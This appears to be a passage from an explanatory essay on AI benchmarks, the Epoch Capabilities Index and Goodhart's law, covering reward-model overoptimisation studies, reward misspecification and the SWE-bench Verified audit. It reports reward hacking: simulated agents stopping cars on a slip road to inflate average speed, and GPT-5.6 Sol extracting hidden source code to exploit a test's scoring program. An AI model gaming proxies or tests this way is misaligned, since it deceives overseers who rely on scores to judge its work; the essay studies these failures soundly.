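Each row compares the same model with itself, so the gap shows how much Astra gains from keeping its reasoning, not further progress. Plotting Opus 5's 30.2 per cent in July and then Astra's 99.9 per cent in September mixes a change of model with a change of harness. Astra's 62.7 per cent is comparable with earlier models' scores because they used the same interface. The higher score still indicates what a customer with access to OpenAI's features can get. With those features, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

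The same issue had already caused a dispute in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and the model scored 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and condensing old context raised the score to 38.3 per cent, above Opus 5's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to all customers, were not developed for the benchmark, and come with a clear statement of the cost. Some of the gap between the two July models in the first table may therefore be due to the harness. But OpenAI's models improved greatly between July and September with or without retained reasoning.

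Chollet does rule out harnesses built specifically for the games. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and zero on an unfamiliar one. By late July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a system that scored 100 per cent on the public demonstration games, which anyone can study beforehand. The main scores come from a semi-private set.

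### How the index works

The Epoch index assumes that one number, A, describes a model's ability, and that two more describe each benchmark: its difficulty D and its slope s. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + exp(−s(A − D)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point.

Epoch estimates all three quantities together from a large table of results. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different exams. If models that do well elsewhere do badly on a benchmark, the fit gives that benchmark a high difficulty. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent before a model gets a value.

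Suppose that ability on the index rises by a steady 15 points a year. The table shows what this implies for a single test, using an invented slope of 0.4 and the slope of 0.21 that Epoch estimates for ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3.

| Month | Ability minus difficulty | Score, slope 0.4 | Score, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11.25 | 1% | 9% |
| 3 | −7.5 | 5% | 17% |
| 6 | −3.75 | 18% | 31% |
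| 9 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 3.75 | 82% | 69% |
| 15 | 7.5 | 95% | 83% |

With the steeper slope, a score rises from 5 to 95 per cent over about 15 index points, or a year. Most of that rise happens within six months, even though ability grows at a steady rate. With a slope of 0.21, the same rise takes 28 points, or nearly two years. On WeirdML, a programming benchmark with a slope of 0.08, it would take 74 points, or about five years. Steady growth in the index therefore implies an abrupt rise in scores only on tests with steep slopes.

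Scores on a benchmark rise steeply when its problems are about equally hard, because models become able to solve most of them at about the same time. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for test designers: questions of similar difficulty separate models well within a narrow range of ability, while a wide mix of difficulties covers more of the range but less precisely.

### Dating the rise in advance

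From Opus 4.6 to Astra, the index rose by 12 points and the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.25 per cent, Opus 4.6's score at launch, to 62.7 per cent. That requires a slope of about 0.54, or 0.48 if Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent, as Henry and colleagues reported in an April revision of their paper. With ARC-AGI's slope, the same 12 points would have raised the launch score only to about 3 per cent. A slope of 0.54 is plausible, given the squared scoring and the way models either understand a game or don't, but this estimate is calculated from the scores it is supposed to explain.

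A forecaster in April had only scores near zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. Suppose that the forecaster took GPT-5.5's score and index value, assumed a slope, and extended the trend at 14 points a year:

| Assumed slope | Implied difficulty | Forecast date for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 172 | Spring 2027 |
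| 0.21 | 185 | Early 2028 |
| 0.08 | 227 | Early 2031 |

All three curves pass exactly through the April score, but they reach 50 per cent too late, since Astra passed that mark in September 2026. A score of exactly zero, like Grok-4.20's at launch, is even less useful, because it shows only that the difficulty is above some level.

By late July the forecaster would have had higher scores to use. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* had reported a score of 1.5 per cent, then a record, and Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent. A curve through these two points has a slope of 0.87 and predicts 98 per cent for a model with Astra's index value of 167. Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Adding GPT-5.6 Sol would have made the forecaster less confident in any curve, because it scored 7.8 per cent, about a quarter of Opus 5's score, with an index value only half a point lower. On a curve with a slope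 of 0.4, a half-point increase should raise a score of 7.8 per cent to about 9.5.

Uncertainty in the index explains part of this, since the 90 per cent intervals for both July models are nearly six points wide. But even a forecaster who knew the trend precisely would have needed good estimates of the difficulty and slope, which are easiest to measure when the rise is well under way.

### One number for many abilities

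The index is itself a proxy. Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are diverse, widely used and economically valuable, and acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular ones. It can combine them because models that score well on one tend to score well on others. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests that this may be because models have an underlying general ability, or because companies work on many separate skills before each release. If the second explanation is right, a rising index gives much less reason to expect progress on an unfamiliar kind of test such as ARC-AGI-3.

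A single ability scale is especially ill-suited to tests that are easy for people but hard for models. To address this, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives every test-taker four ability scores instead of one. A single score can also miss ways in which a model has become worse. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer frontier model, to be more intelligent but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful.

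Whether the trend looks straight also depends on the index's units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain as going from 115 to 130. The S-curve that Epoch assumes sets the size of a point, and a different assumption could stretch some parts of the scale more than others. Epoch agrees that the things people care about need not rise in a straight line with the index. When it launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

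### Did the trend break in 2024?

Epoch's current figure of 14 points a year applies to reasoning models, which are trained to produce intermediate reasoning before they answer and first appeared in September 2024. Earlier leading models, and later ones without this training, improved by 6 points a year. Extending that older trend to September 2026 gives an index value of about 145, more than 20 points below Astra's. At that value, almost any curve that fits the ARC-AGI-3 scores would have predicted no visible rise in them by that date.

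Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later data. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Across these three, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to all other models, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML's second version, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier results.

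The three measures that sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. Epoch therefore warns that other abilities may not have accelerated as much. The essay on the y-axis suggests that the break itself could be an artefact of measurement. People design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the mix of tests changes along with the models, and this could bend the index and the time horizon at the same moment. If so, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems. There is some evidence that the break is not purely an artefact, because reasoning and non-reasoning models were both on sale in early 2025 and differed on the same scale. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, scored 137.6 on the index in February 2025, while the small reasoning model o3-mini had scored 141.5 a month earlier.

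In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the break belongs to single laboratories. Epoch's table allows a rough check, using the best model that each company had released by three dates:

| Company | August 2023 | September 2024 | September 2026 | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 129.1 | 161.7 | 2.6 | 16.3 |
| Anthropic | 119.5 | 130.0 | 162.5 | 9.7 | 16.2 |
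| Google | 114.7 | 127.2 | 157.1 | 11.5 | 15.0 |

All three companies sped up, OpenAI by far the most. It led with GPT-4 and then hardly improved on it for over a year, which accounts for much of the slow trend before the break. Anthropic and Google were catching up in that period, and may have improved faster than a leader could. The early values are also uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for Google's 2023 model runs from 106 to 127, so its earlier rate could be anything from zero to about 20 points a year.

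## Reward models and benchmarks under optimisation pressure

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human preferences. Having people judge every answer during training would take too long, so the companies train a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like an answer. They then train the chatbot to get higher scores from the reward model. The answers improve at first, but they can later get worse even though the scores keep rising.

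Goodhart's law strictly applies to an over-optimised reward model because the model no longer reliably tracks what it was meant to measure, whereas most of the earlier measures were sound but hard to interpret. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that Goodhart effects matter more when a proxy is optimised more powerfully, which makes them especially important in AI.

### Four ways to break a proxy

Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants differ in why the link between proxy and goal fails. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of them with a basketball team that chooses its players by height alone. A children's team with the same policy can illustrate all four:

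| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It matches the goal only roughly | The tallest child is usually not the best player |
| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | An exceptionally tall child may have a growth disorder that makes running hard |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does not raise the goal | Tall children play better partly because they are older, and growth hormone would not give a child more years of practice |
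| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the proxy | Children who know the policy put lifts in their shoes |

Regressional error is the easiest to correct. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, and the two are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average. The score overstates the difference, but choosing the highest-scoring answer is still the best policy. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because results from the ordinary range don't show where the relationship between score and quality stops holding.

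### Optimising against an imitation of human judgement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. Having people judge the answers would have required a very large number of judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They scored pairs of answers with it and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these preferences. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

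They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they change the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. At 4 nats, a typical answer is e^4, or about 55, times as probable as before. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score R followed these formulas:

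Best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. The original model has a gold score of zero. To see how best-of-n behaves, take invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, and suppose that the proxy score rises as 1.2d:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence in nats | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
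| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 4.8 | 0 |

The best choice is to sample about 147 answers. Someone who saw only the proxy score would keep sampling, and after 24 million answers, the one they selected would be no better, on average, than the model's first attempt. The last row is outside the range that Gao and colleagues tested. They chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, or 6 nats, then confirmed it with up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

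The improvement and the decline both required much more divergence with reinforcement learning, so the same number of nats can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

The simple regressional error described above cannot explain the decline, because with that error alone, true quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy gives longer answers higher scores even when they are far too long.

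### Better reward models and more preferences

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score began to decline later. In the example above, halving β would double both the best gold score and the d at which it occurs. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model hardly mattered, as models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence.

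Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. If the data are the limiting factor, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter.

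Collecting new preferences during training may be more effective, because the reward model learns from the kinds of answers the chatbot currently gives. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β·d·ln k to the gold score. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes α and β stay the same in every round.

Direct alignment methods, which train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard.

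In both setups, an AI model stood in for people. Human raters can also prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want, and an experiment that treats the gold score as the truth cannot detect this.

### Stronger agents and sudden failures

Gao and colleagues saw a gradual decline as they increased the optimisation pressure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made agents more capable, mainly by using larger networks, and found that some proxies failed abruptly. They trained the agents in four simulations with nine deliberately flawed rewards, then scored them on the intended reward.

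| Simulation | Flawed rewards | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was to keep journeys short, but the agent earned reward for high average speed. Agents with small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped the cars on the slip road. This raised average speed, but it also raised average journey time because the stopped cars made no progress.

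Suppose ten cars each have 10 kilometres to drive. If the last car merges, they all travel at 85 km/h and arrive in about 7 minutes. If it waits on the slip road, the other nine travel at 100 km/h and arrive in 6 minutes. The average speed rises to 90 km/h, even counting the waiting car's speed as zero. But if that car is still waiting after an hour, the average journey time is already more than 11 minutes.

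As the size of the networks increased in steps, the agents became gradually more capable, but then they switched strategies and the proxy suddenly failed. A developer who saw only average speed would have mistaken the switch for an improvement. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to catch every such failure.

Checking whether the proxy and the true reward were correlated would not have given a reliable warning either. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some where the true reward later fell. It was negative in the traffic example.

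Some of these failures depend on what counts as the true reward. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both infections and average restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward also penalised the political damage from acting before people could see the danger. Some governments might have preferred the larger networks' policy. The traffic example is a clearer failure, since few people would think it good traffic management to block a slip road permanently.

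Pan and colleagues also tried to detect problematic agents by comparing their actions with those of an agent that people had already checked. Each detector they reported did little better than chance on at least one of five tests. A developer could train agents to avoid behaviour that a detector flags, but the detector would then become another proxy under optimisation pressure.

These results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger language models did not over-optimise more, but that finding came from only two model sizes. Their models also started out producing ordinary answers, whereas Pan and colleagues' agents learned their behaviour from the flawed reward itself, so a larger network may have had more opportunity to learn a new exploit.

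### When to stop optimising

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the decline geometrically. In a simulation with a finite number of states and actions, an agent's behaviour can be represented as a point that records how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a region with flat walls, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which its score rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, optimising the proxy improves both scores at first, but the true score can start to fall when the point reaches a wall.

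Imagine someone who wants to get as far north as possible in a triangular room but has a compass that points north-east. The west wall is 9 metres long, the south wall is 18 metres long, and a slanting wall joins their far ends. Starting from the south-west corner, the walker follows the compass to the slanting wall and is then 6 metres north of the start. The walker can then get farther north-east only by sliding east along the wall. Sliding to the wall's eastern end increases the distance from the start, measured north-east, from 8.5 to 12.7 metres, but leaves the walker no farther north than at the start.

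A small change in the proxy can also produce a very different result. If the compass pointed 26 degrees east of north, the walker would finish at the northern end of the slanting wall, 9 metres north, but at 27 degrees they would finish at the eastern end.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping early can avoid a decline in the true reward if the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward is known. If the angle is at most θ, training should stop once each unit of movement raises the proxy by less than sin θ times the fastest possible rate. For a compass error of at most 45 degrees, the limit is 0.71 metres of compass progress per metre walked. The walker makes only 0.32 metres per metre along the slanting wall, so under this rule the walker should stop there.

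The rule is cautious because it guards against a decline for every direction the true reward might have. If the walker's real goal were due east, also 45 degrees from the compass direction, stopping at the wall would give up 12 of a possible 18 metres. In the experiments, early stopping always prevented a decline, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment.

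Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The effect is therefore common in small simulations with randomly generated rewards, but we can infer little from this about how often it occurs with rewards that people design. For a chatbot, a reliable limit on the angle is hard to find, because that requires knowing how wrong the reward model can be.

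### Rare errors and the KL penalty

To limit over-optimisation, developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked much like early stopping. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty's protection depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

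Suppose the probability of an error above t points is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores at least 1,000 points too high. If a model gave such answers 1 per cent of the time and ordinary ones otherwise, its average proxy reward would rise by at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. With errors above a million points, the same gain would take only one such answer in 100,000 and a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. In either case the model's usefulness would hardly change, and the penalty would be tiny. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, raising the average error by 10 points would take at least 50 nats.

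Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed error, some model can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and no gain in true value, though training may not find such a model. But they also prove that weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit.

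In tests of two open reward models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for unusually high-scoring text also found nothing that would make the exploit worthwhile. These results are somewhat reassuring about those two models, though a search can miss rare errors.

But if these models are typical, the optimistic theorem seems to rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably occurs because independence fails in practice, with the features that make the reward model overrate an answer also making the answer worse. If so, light tails alone are not enough to make a reward model safe to optimise.

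### The SWE-bench Verified audit

Benchmarks come under similar pressure when developers use them to compare and advertise their models. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public projects, became a standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI released it in 2024. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it solves the problem if its changed code passes all the hidden tests.

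By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Experienced programmers found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. Others checked for fixes to separate bugs. A model that solved every problem in the benchmark except these 82 would score 83.6 per cent, only slightly above the record.

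These faults are test errors that make scores too low. Optimisation pressure on the benchmark did not cause them, and correcting the tests would fix them.

The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems or their solutions in training, which can inflate their scores. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three reproduced details of some original solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only its ID. The published examples show that the models had seen this material, but not how much of each model's score came from it.

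Benchmark problems can end up in training data by accident, because they come from public code that many companies use for training. This still makes the score an unreliable proxy, in a way similar to Goodhart's law. Training lowers the loss on text that happens to contain the answers, so the score can rise without a matching improvement in the model's ability to repair unfamiliar code.

The two problems also interact, because a test that requires a function name the task never mentions will reject most sound solutions but accept a memorised one. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the test required a detail from the software's later release notes, and the model's reasoning included it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the record score, although OpenAI does not claim that they account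 for the rise.

Suppose two models can each solve 334 of the 418 problems without known faults, and one has also memorised the answers to 31 faulty ones. They would score 67 and 73 per cent despite being equally good at programming. Correcting the tests would help both models, but a fair comparison would also need new problems that neither had been trained on.

New test problems would not stop a model from exploiting the scoring program. METR found such an exploit when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code during a test. Developers who reward models in training for passing automated tests may also reward shortcuts that the tests fail to catch. METR's result does not show whether the model's training reward taught it to cheat.

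OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro, where its checks found fewer and milder signs that models had already seen the problems. OpenAI also favours tests with privately written problems and human graders, which cost more but make it harder to score points with memorised answers.
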